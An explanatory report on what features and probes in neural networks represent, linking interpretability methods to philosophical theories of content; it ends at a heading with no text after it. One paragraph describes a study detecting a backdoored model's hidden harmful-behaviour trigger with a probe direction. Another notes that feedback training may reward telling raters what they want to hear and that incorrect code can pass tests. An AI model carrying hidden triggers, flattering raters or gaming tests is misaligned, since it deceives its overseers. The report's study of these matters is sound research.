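# What a Neural Network Feature or Probe Represents, and How to Specify Its Referent

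## Features, probes and the question of what they represent

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies the computations inside trained neural networks. Developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, as Barez, Wu and colleagues put it in their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), so researchers have to look inside afterwards. They often report that one part of a network represents the truth of a sentence, another the Golden Gate Bridge, and another a square on a game board. Such a report links a pattern of numbers to something the numbers are about, and it can be wrong about that link even when every measurement behind it is right. Philosophers use "content" for what a state is about, and they were debating what determines the content of thoughts, words and maps long before anyone trained a neural network.

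### Activations and directions

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another. An activation is the list, or vector, that a given layer computes at a given position for a given input. A position is a word or word fragment in a text, or a small patch of the picture in a vision transformer, a network that processes pictures.

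Transformers, the design behind current language models, keep one running vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) called this vector the residual stream. Each layer computes something from the vector and adds the result back to it, so at any depth the stream equals the initial encoding of the input plus everything the layers have added so far. The vector has hundreds of entries in small models and can have tens of thousands in large ones. One could rotate the coordinate system, adjust the network's weights to match, and get a network that behaves exactly as before, so there is no particular reason to expect any single entry to stand for anything.

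Researchers therefore look at directions. A direction is a vector *v* of length one, and the projection of an activation *h* onto it, written *v* · *h*, is the sum of the products of their corresponding entries. The projection measures how far the activation extends along *v*. For example, suppose a toy stream has two entries and *v* is (0.6, 0.8). If a picture of a dog produces the activation (5, 10), its projection is 0.6 × 5 + 0.8 × 10 = 11. If a picture of a car produces (4, −3), its projection is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. If, over thousands of ordinary pictures, the projection is high when there is a dog and near zero when there is none, it is natural to call *v* the dog direction, though so far the name describes only this pattern in the projection.

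Real networks contain similar examples. *When Structured Sparse Autoencoders Learn Consistent Concepts Across Modalities* (2026) describes one feature that is active on images of dogs in settings from boats to living rooms and on the words "puppy" and "dog", another for dogs with their tongues out, and another for pugs. The linear representation hypothesis holds that every concept has its own direction. Barez and colleagues treat it as an approximation that works in some settings and has known counterexamples.

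A network in superposition stores more features than its activations have dimensions by giving them nearly perpendicular directions. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022), a small network fitted five features into a plane, arranged as a pentagon, when each feature was rarely active. Features stored this way interfere with one another, because each active feature also registers faintly along the directions of the others. A single neuron may also respond to several unrelated properties.

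### Finding a feature and interfering with it

A probe is a classifier or regression that a researcher trains to read a labelled property from activations. To train a dog probe, the researcher runs a few thousand pictures through the network, half of them with dogs, records the activations *h*, and fits weights *w* and a constant *b* so that *w* · *h* + *b* is positive for the dogs and negative for the rest. Scaling the fitted *w* to length one gives a direction, and this is one common way to find a dog direction. If the probe also does well on new pictures, the property is decodable, meaning that the activations contain enough information to recover it. Later layers may never use that information, however. A flexible enough probe may even compute the property from other information in the activations, which is why Barez and colleagues recommend using simple probes and comparing the results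 with a run on random labels.

A probe's label can be only a loose description of the direction it names. In 2024 MacDiarmid and colleagues, whose work Barez and colleagues describe, studied a language model with a hidden trigger for harmful behaviour. They built a direction from pairs of prompts in which an assistant answers yes or no when asked whether it is doing something dangerous. The prompts contained neither the trigger nor the behaviour. Yet a randomly chosen input with the trigger projected higher on that direction than one without it more than 99% of the time. MacDiarmid and colleagues' explanation was that the two groups of inputs lie so far apart that many directions would separate them, so the separation alone does not show that this direction represents danger.

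A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train, without labels, to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set, often two to sixteen times as many directions as the activation has entries. An encoder turns the activation *h* into a list of strengths *z*, most of them zero. A decoder *D* multiplies each strength by its direction and adds up the results. In the standard version, training minimises ‖*h* − *D*(*z*)‖² + λ‖*z*‖₁, where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises the total of the strengths, and λ sets the balance between them. Each learned direction is a sparse feature. Training doesn't name the features, so a person or a model has to look at the inputs on which each one is strongest and describe what they share. In *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026), a model that handles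 both pictures and text does this from a grid of nine pictures, with a prompt written on the assumption that the feature "looks for some particular thing". It described one feature as "white and brown dogs". That is a reasonable guess from nine pictures, but *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) warns that such guesses may fail for features that are not tied to one spot in the picture.

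Probes and sparse autoencoders only read activations. To learn whether the network uses what they find, researchers change an activation partway through a run and observe the output. Ablation removes part of the activation. Subtracting the component along the dog direction, *h* − (*v* · *h*)*v*, changes the dog picture's activation from (5, 10) to (−1.6, 1.2), whose projection is zero. Steering adds a multiple of the direction. Adding 11*v* changes the car picture's activation from (4, −3) to (10.6, 5.8), whose projection is 11, the same as the dog picture's before ablation. Patching copies all or part of an activation from one run into another, for instance the dog picture's (5, 10) into the same place in the run on the car picture. If the network's answer then moves from "car" towards "dog", the copied activation affects the answer.

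An ablation may change nothing only because the network carries the same information elsewhere, and a steering vector may disturb several features at once. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) includes a useful control, which is to steer equally hard along a random direction and check that the output does not change in the same way.

### Two meanings of "feature"

So far, this report has used "feature" to mean something inside the network. Much of the literature uses the word differently, and its meaning sometimes shifts within a single paper. In older machine learning, features were attributes of the input data, such as a patient's age. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) contrasts this with the newer usage, in which features are abstractions internal to the model. Not everyone has adopted the newer usage. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Antibody Language Models Using SAEs* (2025)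 defines features as human-interpretable properties that activations encode. Barez and colleagues define a feature as a geometric structure in activation space that both predicts the presence of a concept and has a causal bearing on it. Even among people who agree that features are internal, the word may mean a neuron, a direction or a node in a circuit, as *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out.

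*Toy Models of Superposition* shows how hard it is to define "feature". Elhage and colleagues considered three definitions. A feature might be any function of the input, but then a mixture of cat and car would count as much as cat does. It might be any property that people can understand, but a network that predicts how proteins fold could detect a chemical structure that nobody yet understands. They tentatively settled on a property of the input to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. All three definitions make a feature a function or property of the input, but they illustrate the third by saying that curve detectors "are a feature", and a curve detector is a neuron.

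The philosopher Iwan Williams collected slips of this kind in a 2024 essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, and traced them to blurring a distinction that philosophers of mind routinely draw between a representation's vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the internal thing that does the representing, and the content is what it represents. On a road map, the printed line is the vehicle, and the road is part of the content. In the network, the vehicle is the activation's value along the dog direction, and the content is whatever that value is about. We can avoid the confusion by using "feature" only for the unit or direction inside the network and "property" for the characteristic of inputs, or of the world, that a feature may track.

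The distinction between content and vehicle matters because the two raise different research questions. Whether a vision model represents dogs or merely fluffy-looking things, to use Williams's example, is a question about content. Questions about vehicles include whether the model does so with one neuron or a direction across many, and in which layer. A researcher can answer these precisely and still not know what the model represents. One reader commented on the essay that this ambiguity is less troublesome, and that it is harder to separate features that researchers find by their local statistics from features they find by their effect on the whole computation. This is a fair point about vehicles, and it matters in practice because a sparse autoencoder finds patterns in activations whereas patching measures effects, but it doesn't settle the question of content.

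### Rival contents for the dog direction

Suppose the network answers questions about pictures in one word, and its developers trained it on pictures labelled by human annotators. When the pictures are ordinary and the question is "Which animal is this?", at least four accounts of what the dog direction represents fit equally well. It may represent dogs, or furry shapes if most furry things in those pictures were dogs. It may represent the training label, so that a high value means "annotators would have labelled this 'dog'". Or it may be a cue to output "dog", which concerns the network's upcoming answer more than anything in the picture. These accounts lead to different predictions for less ordinary inputs.

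| New picture and question | Dogs | Furry shapes | The training label "dog" | A cue to output "dog" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hairless dog: "Which animal is this?" | high | low | high | high |
| A long-haired cat: "Which animal is this?" | low | high | low | low |
| A wolf, where the annotators labelled wolves "dog": "Which animal is this?" | low | high | high | high |
| A poodle on a sofa: "What colour is the sofa?" | high | high | high | low |

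The last column assumes that the network gives the answer it was trained to give, which for the wolf is "dog". No two columns are the same, so these four inputs would distinguish the candidates if each prediction were certain to hold. But a state that represents dogs can also be high on a wolf by mistake, and the high value is then not evidence that the state represents furry shapes. Deciding whether it is a mistake requires an account of what determines a state's content, and philosophers have proposed several.

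Similar rival interpretations occur in real networks. *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) compares two sparse features on annotated photographs of birds. One activates most strongly on several related categories, so it seems to track a kind of bird. The other activates most strongly on birds with white throats and black eyes from many categories, so it seems to track that appearance.

The training label is harder to rule out as what a feature represents. *SALVE* (2025) reports sparse features in image classifiers that line up with single training classes, including "English springer", a breed of spaniel. Heat maps of the image regions behind that feature highlight the dog, which *SALVE* counts as strong evidence for a meaningful concept. The maps are evidence against the feature tracking the lawn behind the dog. But a springer spaniel and an animal that annotators labelled "English springer"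 occupy the same pixels, so no heat map can show which of the two the feature represents.

### Whether, what and under which aspect

Asking what the dog direction represents combines three questions: whether it represents anything, which object or property it represents, and under which aspect it does so.

All four columns of the table presuppose that the direction represents something. Machine learning researchers often call any intermediate activation a representation, and in that sense the direction trivially does. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter sense, in which a representation is an internal component whose function is to encode information about something outside the system and thereby to drive appropriate behaviour. A direction could match the presence of dogs perfectly and still not be a representation in this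 sense, for instance if it were a by-product of earlier processing that no later layer used. Ramsey (2016), in *Untangling two questions about mental representation*, argued that explaining how a state functions as a representation is a different task from explaining why it has its particular content, and that some theories that seem to compete actually explain different things.

The table's columns differ on which object or property the direction represents. Dogs and furry shapes are different, and a picture could show one without the other, even if no picture in the training set does.

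Aspect is the way a state picks out its referent, the object or property in the world that it is about. Suppose the projection onto a direction is high for one particular dog, which is brown and belongs to a woman called Anna. The state might pick out the dog by colour or by owner, much as two phrases can name one thing in different ways. Gottlob Frege described this difference for language in 1892, and Paperno looks for it inside networks. As long as the dog stays brown and Anna still owns it, the projection may be equally high in either case. If a caption then reports that Anna has sold the dog, the state should change if it picks out the dog by owner, but not if it does so by colour.

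## What could fix content: causes, function and structure

A theory of content specifies which facts make a state represent one thing and not another. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), a philosophical paper on whether language models can refer to the world, gives two requirements for such a theory. The facts must not involve meaning, or the theory would assume what it should explain. The theory must also allow for error, because a state that could never be wrong about dogs would not represent dogs. Some philosophers doubt that scientists need such a theory before they can use the idea of representation. Richmond, in *What Is a Theory of Neural Representation For?*, argues that we can understand representational explanations in neuroscience without first defining representation, and Frances Egan treats content as only a gloss on a computation. But a researcher who has to label a feature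 either "dog" or "furry shape" still needs a basis for choosing.

### Correlation and information

Smoke is a sign of fire because fires cause smoke. Similarly, one might think the dog direction represents dogs because dogs in the picture cause a high value along it.

Fred Dretske made this idea precise in 1981. As *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024) reports his definition, a state carries the information that *p* exactly when, under suitable background conditions, *p* has a probability of 1 given that state. Suppose that 1,000 pictures produce a high value on the dog direction, and that 980 of them show dogs and 20 show foxes. The probability of a dog given a high value is then 0.98, so the high value carries the information that there is a dog or a fox, but not that there is a dog. Other philosophers require only that the state make *p* more probable. On that definition,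 a high value does carry the information that there is a dog. But it also makes it more probable that the picture shows a furry shape, a lead or a park, so the weaker definition counts far too much as information the state carries.

Jerry Fodor called this difficulty the disjunction problem. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that dogs normally trigger and that a horse triggers one day in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and its response to the horse was correct, though we would like to call it a mistake. The cause of every apparent error becomes part of the content. Interpretability researchers meet the same problem when they list a feature's strongest inputs and find nineteen dogs and a fox. They can call the fox a mistake or widen the label, but they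 can't decide between these from the list alone.

Dretske answered that a state represents what it carries information about at the end of learning, and that later departures from this are errors. This suits networks fairly well because training has a definite last step. However, most classifiers still get some training pictures wrong at that step, so the probability of a dog given a high value falls short of the 1 that Dretske requires. And if the training set contained no foxes, every picture of a dog was also a picture of a dog or a fox, so both contents fit the learning period equally well. A fox would also have produced a high value, which supports "dog or fox" over "dog".

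Correlation also leaves open which point in a causal chain is represented. A dog reflects light, the light strikes a camera sensor, the sensor's readings become pixels, and the early layers turn the pixels into the activations from which the network computes the value on the dog direction. Landau and Keren point out that it is unclear why one point in such a chain should determine the content rather than another. Dretske's definition, applied strictly, favours the points nearest the computed value. The network is a fixed function of its pixels, so a high value guarantees that the pixels form one of the grids that produce high values. It can't guarantee that a dog is present, because a good painting of a dog would produce the same pixels.

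The path is even longer for a language model that has only processed text. Somebody sees a coconut and writes a sentence about it, which ends up in the training data. Goldstein and Levinstein think that such a chain may be enough to connect the model's activations with coconuts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* compares the model to the many people who have never been near enriched uranium but can think about it because they learned of it from others. Williams (2025) cautions in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* that people often write about things that are absent, past or fictional, so the word "coconut" is a poor indicator of nearby coconuts. The uranium comparison shows that a chain of testimony can pass on content, but neither it nor such a weak correlation explains what gives a state at the end of the chain its content.

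### Fodor's asymmetric dependence

Fodor tried to solve the disjunction problem while keeping a causal account of content. He proposed that a concept represents the thing whose causal link to it supports all the other causal links. Goldstein and Levinstein illustrate this with the concept of a zebra, which both zebras and cleverly painted mules can cause. Painted mules cause the concept only because zebras do, but zebras would still cause it even if painted mules never did.

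Applied to the dog direction, Fodor's proposal requires that foxes would stop producing high values if dogs did, but that dogs would still produce them if foxes stopped. One could try to test this by retraining one copy of the network until it stops responding to dogs, and another until it stops responding to foxes, then showing each copy the other animal. The test would be rough at best, because retraining changes much else in the network, whereas Fodor's conditions concern only the links from dogs and foxes to high values.

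The main objection is that Fodor assumes, without explaining why, that the response to foxes depends on the response to dogs. Saying that the network mistakes foxes for dogs would presuppose that the state means "dog", which the theory was supposed to establish. The assumption may also be false. If dogs and foxes both produce high values through their fur and pointed muzzles, then neither response depends on the other, and both depend on the response to fur and muzzles. By Fodor's own conditions, the state would then represent fur and muzzles.

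A better answer is that training rewarded the network for its response to dogs, and foxes produce high values only because they look similar. This answer doesn't presuppose any content, but it relies on the network's history, and it is not clear what asymmetric dependence adds once we have that history.

### Functions and the users of a state

According to teleosemantic theories, a state represents what it has the function of indicating, or of helping the system respond to. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because it helped our ancestors survive and so explains why we have hearts. A damaged heart that pumps badly still has that function. Similarly, a state misrepresents when it fails to perform its function. Neurons in the visual cortex, for example, have the function of detecting edges, so one that fires when there is no edge misrepresents.

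Ruth Millikan, whose 1984 book is the classic statement of the view, based a state's content on the parts of the system that use it. The content is roughly the condition that must hold for those parts to do their job in the way that explains why they exist. For example, a frog's detector might fire at small, dark, moving things and make its tongue snap. Snapping fed the frog's ancestors only when the thing was food, so on Millikan's approach the detector's firing means something like "food here". Karen Neander instead based content on what the detector itself evolved to respond to. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, her answer for toads was small, dark, moving objects. If a frog snaps at a lead pellet, it has misrepresented the pellet on Millikan's theory but represented it correctly on Neander's, even though the pellet isn't food.

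A similar disagreement arises for the dog direction, and neither approach leads directly to the conclusion that it represents dogs. The later layers use the direction, turning a high value into the answer "dog". Training kept the weights of those layers because their answers matched the annotators' labels. On an approach like Millikan's, one can therefore argue that a high value means "annotators would label this 'dog'", so that a high value for a wolf is correct if the annotators called wolves dogs. On an approach like Neander's, a high value would instead mean whichever visible property the earlier layers learned to respond to, perhaps a certain combination of fur and muzzle.

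Nicholas Shea's *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) offers a more exact account, based on task functions. A task function is an outcome that a system was selected or trained to produce. To identify one, Shea looks for a process that stabilised the system's tendency to produce the outcome. Williams lists three such processes: natural selection, the outcome's contribution to the individual's survival, and learning from feedback. A state's content is then whatever the state must correlate or correspond with to explain the system's success at the task. The task depends on which property caused the tendency to persist. Frogs snap at small black flying things, but the tendency persisted because those things were mostly flies, or nutritious, so the frog's task is to catch flies or nutritious things.

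Goldstein and Levinstein argue that training resembles natural selection closely enough to create functions. They don't think it matters that mutations are random while training adjusts each weight in the direction that reduces the error. Shea's account already counts learning from feedback as a source of functions, so it hardly needs the comparison with evolution.

### What a language model's task is

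Developers first train a language model to predict the next token, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. At each step, the training procedure computes the loss −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. If that token is "Warsaw", the loss is about 0.11 if the model gave it a probability of 0.9 and about 2.3 if the model gave it 0.1. The procedure then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. No term in the formula stands for Poland or for whether a sentence is true, so if people usually finish a certain sentence with a falsehood, this training favours the falsehood. Williams concludes that the task function of a model with only this training is to produce probable continuations.

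Many models then go through reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, often under instructions to prefer helpful and honest ones. A second network, the reward model, learns from their choices to predict which answers people prefer, and its scores guide further training of the language model. Williams argues that false answers tend to lose these comparisons because they are false, so the model acquires the task of giving answers that fit the facts. *The Vector Grounding Problem* reaches a similar conclusion, distinguishing the model's proximate function, which is still to predict tokens, from an ultimate function of producing factually correct statements.

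To show why this matters, Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków and that the news spreads slowly. Nobody retrains the model, so it still answers "Warsaw". The answer is still right as a prediction of what people write, but it is now wrong as a statement about Poland.

But the argument about human feedback may prove less than Williams wants. The reward follows the raters' judgements, and raters can approve of a false answer that sounds right. Goldstein and Levinstein say that the first stage aims to predict text well and the second aims "to tell people what they want to hear". The reasoning that made probable text the task of the first stage could also make winning approval the task of the second. The three candidates lead to different conclusions in simple cases.

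| Possible task function | "Warsaw", before the raters hear of the move | A true answer to a question that people online usually answer with a joke |
|---|---|---|
| Produce the likeliest continuation | success | failure |
| Give an answer that raters approve of | success | success |
| Give a true answer | failure | success |

Shea's emphasis on causal work suggests that the choice between approval and truth as the task function will vary by subject. If raters look up the capitals of countries, the truth of an answer explains why they preferred it, and accuracy about capitals is a plausible task function. If they judge a medical answer by how confident it sounds, sounding confident explains why they preferred it. Developers also use automatic rewards, for instance when a program the model wrote passes a set of tests. This removes raters' opinions from the process, but it stabilises passing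 the tests, and an incorrect program can pass them.

The task of the whole model doesn't settle what a state inside it represents. A model that only predicts text might do so partly by representing the world. Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that some grasp of physics would help a model predict the words of a physics textbook. Williams imagines a model that has to continue a text by somebody who is bad at geography. It could start from a country's actual capital and then adjust the answer away from the truth. Another model could go directly from "Poland" to the words that usually accompany it. Both models have the same task, but the first has a state about Poland's capital, while the second may have only states about words.

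*The Vector Grounding Problem* suggests that a prompt can also give a model a task about the world. If the prompt lists colour names with their numerical codes and asks for the next code, the correct answer depends on the colour. The paper accepts that whatever the model learns from the prompt is lost afterwards. On Shea's account the case is also doubtful because the prompt supplies examples but no feedback on the model's own answers, so it is hard to see what has stabilised the model's behaviour.

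### The Swampman objection

In 1987 Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally assembling a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of a man. The duplicate, Swampman, walks and talks like the original. But he has no evolutionary history and has never learned anything, so if content depends on history, none of his brain states is about anything. Many people find this hard to accept.

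The case transfers easily to networks. Suppose a random number generator happened to produce exactly the weights of the trained dog network. Unlike an ordinary copy, this accidental network would not owe its weights to the original's training. It would give the same answers, and every probe, ablation and patching experiment would give the same results. Yet on a purely historical theory, only the trained network represents anything.

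Shea accepts part of this, according to Landau and Keren. Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but they acquire it once he starts to interact with his surroundings and learn from feedback, because some of his behaviour then persists as a result of its success. This is plausible for Swampman, who would start learning at once, but less helpful for a network whose weights stay fixed after training, as they usually do. One might argue that the accidental network acquires functions if people keep it running because its answers are good, since its successes then contribute to its survival. That stretches an idea Shea developed mainly for organisms.

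If Shea is right, experiments on a network's activations can't fully determine what the activations represent, and researchers should also treat the network's training record as evidence. Anyone convinced that two identical networks must represent the same things has to look for content inside the network.

### Matching structures

A road map represents a region partly because the distances between marks on the paper match the distances between towns. Structural theories apply this idea to internal states. A structural correspondence pairs states with things in the world so that relations among the states preserve relations among the things. The two sets of relations can be of different kinds. Rats, for example, have neurons called place cells that are each most active in one location. Cells for adjacent places tend to excite each other, so a pattern of excitation corresponds to a pattern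 of distances.

Researchers have found many such correspondences in language models. In a 2021 study that Williams describes, Abdou and colleagues compared text-only models' activations for colour words with a standard three-dimensional map of colours. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, and the match was modest but statistically significant. Gurnee and Tegmark found directions in the Llama-2 models along which places line up by location and events by date.

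These results interest philosophers because of a 2020 thought experiment by Bender and Koller. A very intelligent octopus taps a telegraph cable between two islands and learns to predict the messages so well that it can replace one of the speakers. Bender and Koller conclude that the octopus can't connect the word "coconut" with the fruit because it has never seen one. But if structure can fix content, this lack of contact may not matter, because the octopus could have learned a pattern of relations that matches the relations among things on the islands.

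The mathematician Max Newman raised the classic objection in 1928, in a reply to Bertrand Russell. Given any set of states *A* with a relation *R* among them, and any set of things *B* with the same number of members, we can pair each state *a* with a different thing *f*(*a*). We can then define a relation *S* on *B* that holds between *f*(*a*) and *f*(*b*) exactly when *R* holds between *a* and *b*, so the pairing preserves structure by definition. For example, suppose a network's states for dogs and wolves are close together and its state for cars is far from both. If we pair these states with a teapot, the Moon and Anna's sofa, respectively, and let *S* hold only between the teapot and the Moon, the states correspond structurally to the three objects. If structural correspondence were enough for content, the states would represent those objects.

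One reply is to require *S* to be a real relation, such as similarity or distance, and not an arbitrary list of pairs. This excludes the teapot, but real relations can match in more than one way. Goldstein and Levinstein describe an experiment in which Patel and Pavlick rotated a space of colours by 90 degrees. The rotation moved every colour but preserved the relations among them, so states that match the original arrangement match the rotated one equally well.

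Most defenders of structural theories reply instead that the system has to exploit the correspondence. Williams divides this into two conditions. First, later processing has to be sensitive to the relation among the states. Neurons differ slightly in colour, and their shades might match something in the world, but nothing in the brain responds to those shades. Second, the match has to help explain why the system succeeds. The distances between activity patterns in a frog's brain might match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but that would not explain how the frog catches flies.

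There is some evidence that language models meet the first condition. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick found that a model answered questions about capitals partly by adding a particular vector at certain layers, which moved its answer from "Poland" to "Warsaw". When they added the same vector in other runs, it often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", though it had no effect in 37% of cases.

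The second condition is harder to establish, because the structure of language resembles the structure of the world. If text about turquoise is similar to text about blue, then states that match the statistics of colour words will also match the colours, and the model's success may be due only to the match with the words. Chen and colleagues came close to testing this in 2023. They used a probe to find directions for latitude and longitude in two language models, then pushed the activations for a city away from its true coordinates. The models became much worse at naming the city's country. Williams has reservations about this result because Chen and colleagues scored the answers by their truth, although both models had learned only to predict text, and because they didn't compare the geographical structure with a rival structure of word use.

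Williams proposes an experiment to test whether a model exploits its match with the real relation between countries and capitals or its match with the statistics of the words. A researcher would adjust the activations at some layer to fit each structure more closely, one at a time, and see which adjustment improves performance more. This works only if the two structures differ, which they probably do, since text may well link Australia with Sydney more often than with Canberra. Performance would be measured by the probability of the answers for a model that only predicts text, and by their truth for a model trained to be honest. The structural theory therefore still needs an account of the model's task. *The Vector Grounding Problem* similarly concludes that a structural match can contribute to content only together with causal and historical relations.

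### Measuring how ambiguous a structure is

One could also accept that structures can match in many ways and ask how many interpretations a particular structure leaves open. *Unambiguous Representations in Neural Networks* (Lässig, 2025) proposes measuring the ambiguity of a representation *R* by the conditional entropy *H*(*I*|*R*), the uncertainty about its interpretation *I* that remains once we know *R*. If ten interpretations are equally likely, the ambiguity is log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. If only one is possible, it is zero.

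Lässig trained small networks to recognise handwritten digits, each with ten output neurons, one per digit. He shuffled these neurons and tried to identify them using only the similarities between their incoming weights. He averaged these similarities across five reference networks whose labels he knew, then tried all 3,628,800 orderings of a new network's output neurons and chose the one that best fitted the average. This identified every output neuron correctly in networks trained with dropout, which randomly switches off some neurons during training, but 38% in networks with standard training, where chance was 10%. Both kinds of network recognised digits about equally well.

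The experiment shows that a structure can be asymmetric enough to fit a known template in only one way. When Lässig used just two output neurons, accuracy fell to chance, because two points have only one similarity between them, which stays the same if they are swapped. But the experiment doesn't answer Newman's objection, because the labels came from the reference networks. Someone with only the ten-by-ten table of similarities, without a labelled network to compare it with, could pair its rows with any ten objects. Lässig measured the ambiguity that remains once we know that the candidates are the ten digits and how digits are usually arranged.

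His comparison of training methods also fits poorly with functional theories. Both kinds of network learned the same task from the same feedback, so Shea's account gives little reason to think that their output neurons differ in content. But if the measure tracked content, the networks with standard training would have much less determinate contents than the others. The measure seems more likely to track how consistently a training method reproduces one arrangement.

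### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024 Minyoung Huh and three colleagues proposed an ambitious claim about structure across networks, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even if their training data and objectives differ. The most striking evidence came from comparing vision models with language models, which share no inputs.

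The comparison uses a kernel, a table of how similar a network's activations are for each pair of inputs. For 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia, the vision model yields one table for the pictures and the language model yields another for the captions. The more the tables agree, the more aligned the models are. Centered kernel alignment, or CKA, compares all the similarities at once. Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap is simpler. For each picture, it finds the ten closest pictures in the vision model and the ten captions closest to that picture's caption in the language model, then counts the matches. A picture with three matches scores 0.3, and the result is the average over all pictures. Unrelated models would score about 0.01. Huh and colleagues compared every layer of one model with every layer of the other, reported the best score, and found that scores rose as the models became more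 capable.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, showed that part of this rise is an artefact of size. For unrelated activations with *d* entries on *n* inputs, the CKA score is above zero and grows roughly with *d*/*n*, which went as high as 8 in this comparison. Deeper models also have an advantage because they have more layers to compare, and the best of many chance scores is higher than the best of a few. To correct for both effects, they shuffled the pairing of pictures and captions many times, recomputed the best score each time, and set the new zero at the level that shuffled data exceed only 5% of the time. If the raw score is 0.40 and this level is 0.25, the calibrated score is (0.40 − 0.25)/(1 − 0.25) = 0.2.

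After calibration, the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, while the correlation for nearest-neighbour overlap stayed near 0.85. Gröger and colleagues therefore replaced the Platonic hypothesis with an "Aristotelian" one, that networks converge on which items are close to each other but not on an overall geometry.

You, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?*, replied that this contrast confuses scale with sensitivity to distance. Nearest-neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on numerical similarities. They built a measure that is global but ignores exact distances. For each model, it finds the shortest set of links that joins all 1,024 items into one tree, then counts the links that two models' trees share. Agreement on this measure also rose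 with capability and survived calibration. When they required shared links to have similar lengths as well, the scores fell steeply. They acknowledge that this was partly inevitable, since a stricter requirement always lowers the score. But the rise with capability also flattened, which the stricter requirement alone would not explain. On this evidence, large models increasingly agree on which items are related, both locally and globally, but much less on how far apart those items are.

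How much they share is in dispute. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that nearest-neighbour overlap drops as the set of pictures grows. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes at least part of the drop to the method, because an item's ten nearest neighbours in a larger set are closer to it and so harder to match. In *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026) found that overlap correlated only moderately with capability on the noisy Wikipedia captions (0.46) and more strongly on detailed, carefully human-written ones (0.66). With good captions, the overlap between vision and language models exceeded 0.3, well below the figure of about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. *Platonic Representations under Lossy Observations* (2026) finds that correcting for noise in the captions changes which models rank highest.

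Landau and Keren object to the inference from alignment to reality. Alignment shows that two systems organise their inputs in similar ways, but they argue that it can't determine what any state in either system represents, because it inherits the disjunction problem. They present the result of Gröger and colleagues as a practical instance of that problem, but chance similarity between wide networks is a statistical error that shuffling the data or collecting more of it corrects. The disjunction problem would remain even with unlimited data and perfect alignment.

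For the dog direction, exchanging the content "dog" for "what people call a dog" in both networks leaves every kernel entry unchanged, because a kernel contains only similarities between inputs. The alignment score therefore can't be evidence for one content over the other. It does provide some evidence about coarser questions, since two networks that both group dogs together and separate them from cars presumably don't do so by accident. *Back into Plato's Cave* finds that vision and language models agree well at this level but less well on how the members of a single class are arranged, which is the level at which dogs, wolves and foxes would have to be distinguished.

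The structure that networks share may also come from human classification rather than from reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that models of text, images and sound share a structure, but rejects the Platonic explanation of it. People choose what to photograph and write the captions, so their habits of classification affect both the images and the text. If annotators and caption writers both call wolves dogs, a vision model trained on the labels and a language model trained on the captions will both place wolves among the dogs. This will increase their alignment, but both will be wrong about the wolves if their states represent dogs.

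## Testing a content claim: information, use and error

Theories of content specify what would make a state represent dogs, but a researcher with a trained network also needs to know what to measure. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, Harding (2023) took three conditions widely accepted in the philosophy of cognitive science and turned each into an experiment. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, the network uses that information for its task, and the activations can misrepresent the property. Harding calls these criteria building blocks for a theory of representation and admits that they do little to make content determinate. Even so, many probing studies fall short of them. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026), earlier researchers were tempted to stop once a probe had recovered a property,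 without showing that the model used it.

### The three criteria

Harding starts with a system that performs a task, defined as a set of inputs and a measure of how good each output is. This task stands in for what Shea calls a task function. Harding divides the network at some layer. The upstream part turns an input *s* into an activation *h*(*s*), and the downstream part turns *h*(*s*) into an output. In the dog network, *s* is a picture with a question, and the output is a one-word answer. A property *Z* has a set of labels, such as "dog" and "not dog", and a probe *g* turns *h*(*s*) into a probability distribution over those labels, for example 0.9 for "dog" and 0.1 for "not dog".

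The activations carry information about *Z* if a researcher can train a probe whose average loss on new inputs is below some threshold. The loss on an input is −log₂ of the probability that the probe gave to the true label. Harding justifies this test with the mutual information *I*(*Z*;*h*) = *H*(*Z*) − *H*(*Z*|*h*), the amount by which the activation reduces uncertainty about the label. A probe's expected loss can't be lower than *H*(*Z*|*h*), so the mutual information is at least *H*(*Z*) minus that loss. If half the pictures show dogs, *H*(*Z*) is 1 bit, and a probe with an average loss of 0.2 bits shows that the activations carry at least 0.8 bits about dogs.

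The other two criteria concern what would happen if the activation were different. The network uses the information if reducing it, while leaving the rest of the activation alone, makes the output worse. An activation misrepresents *Z* if moving it towards the true label, without otherwise changing it, makes the output better. The third criterion requires only that misrepresentation be possible.

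### Why decodability is weak evidence

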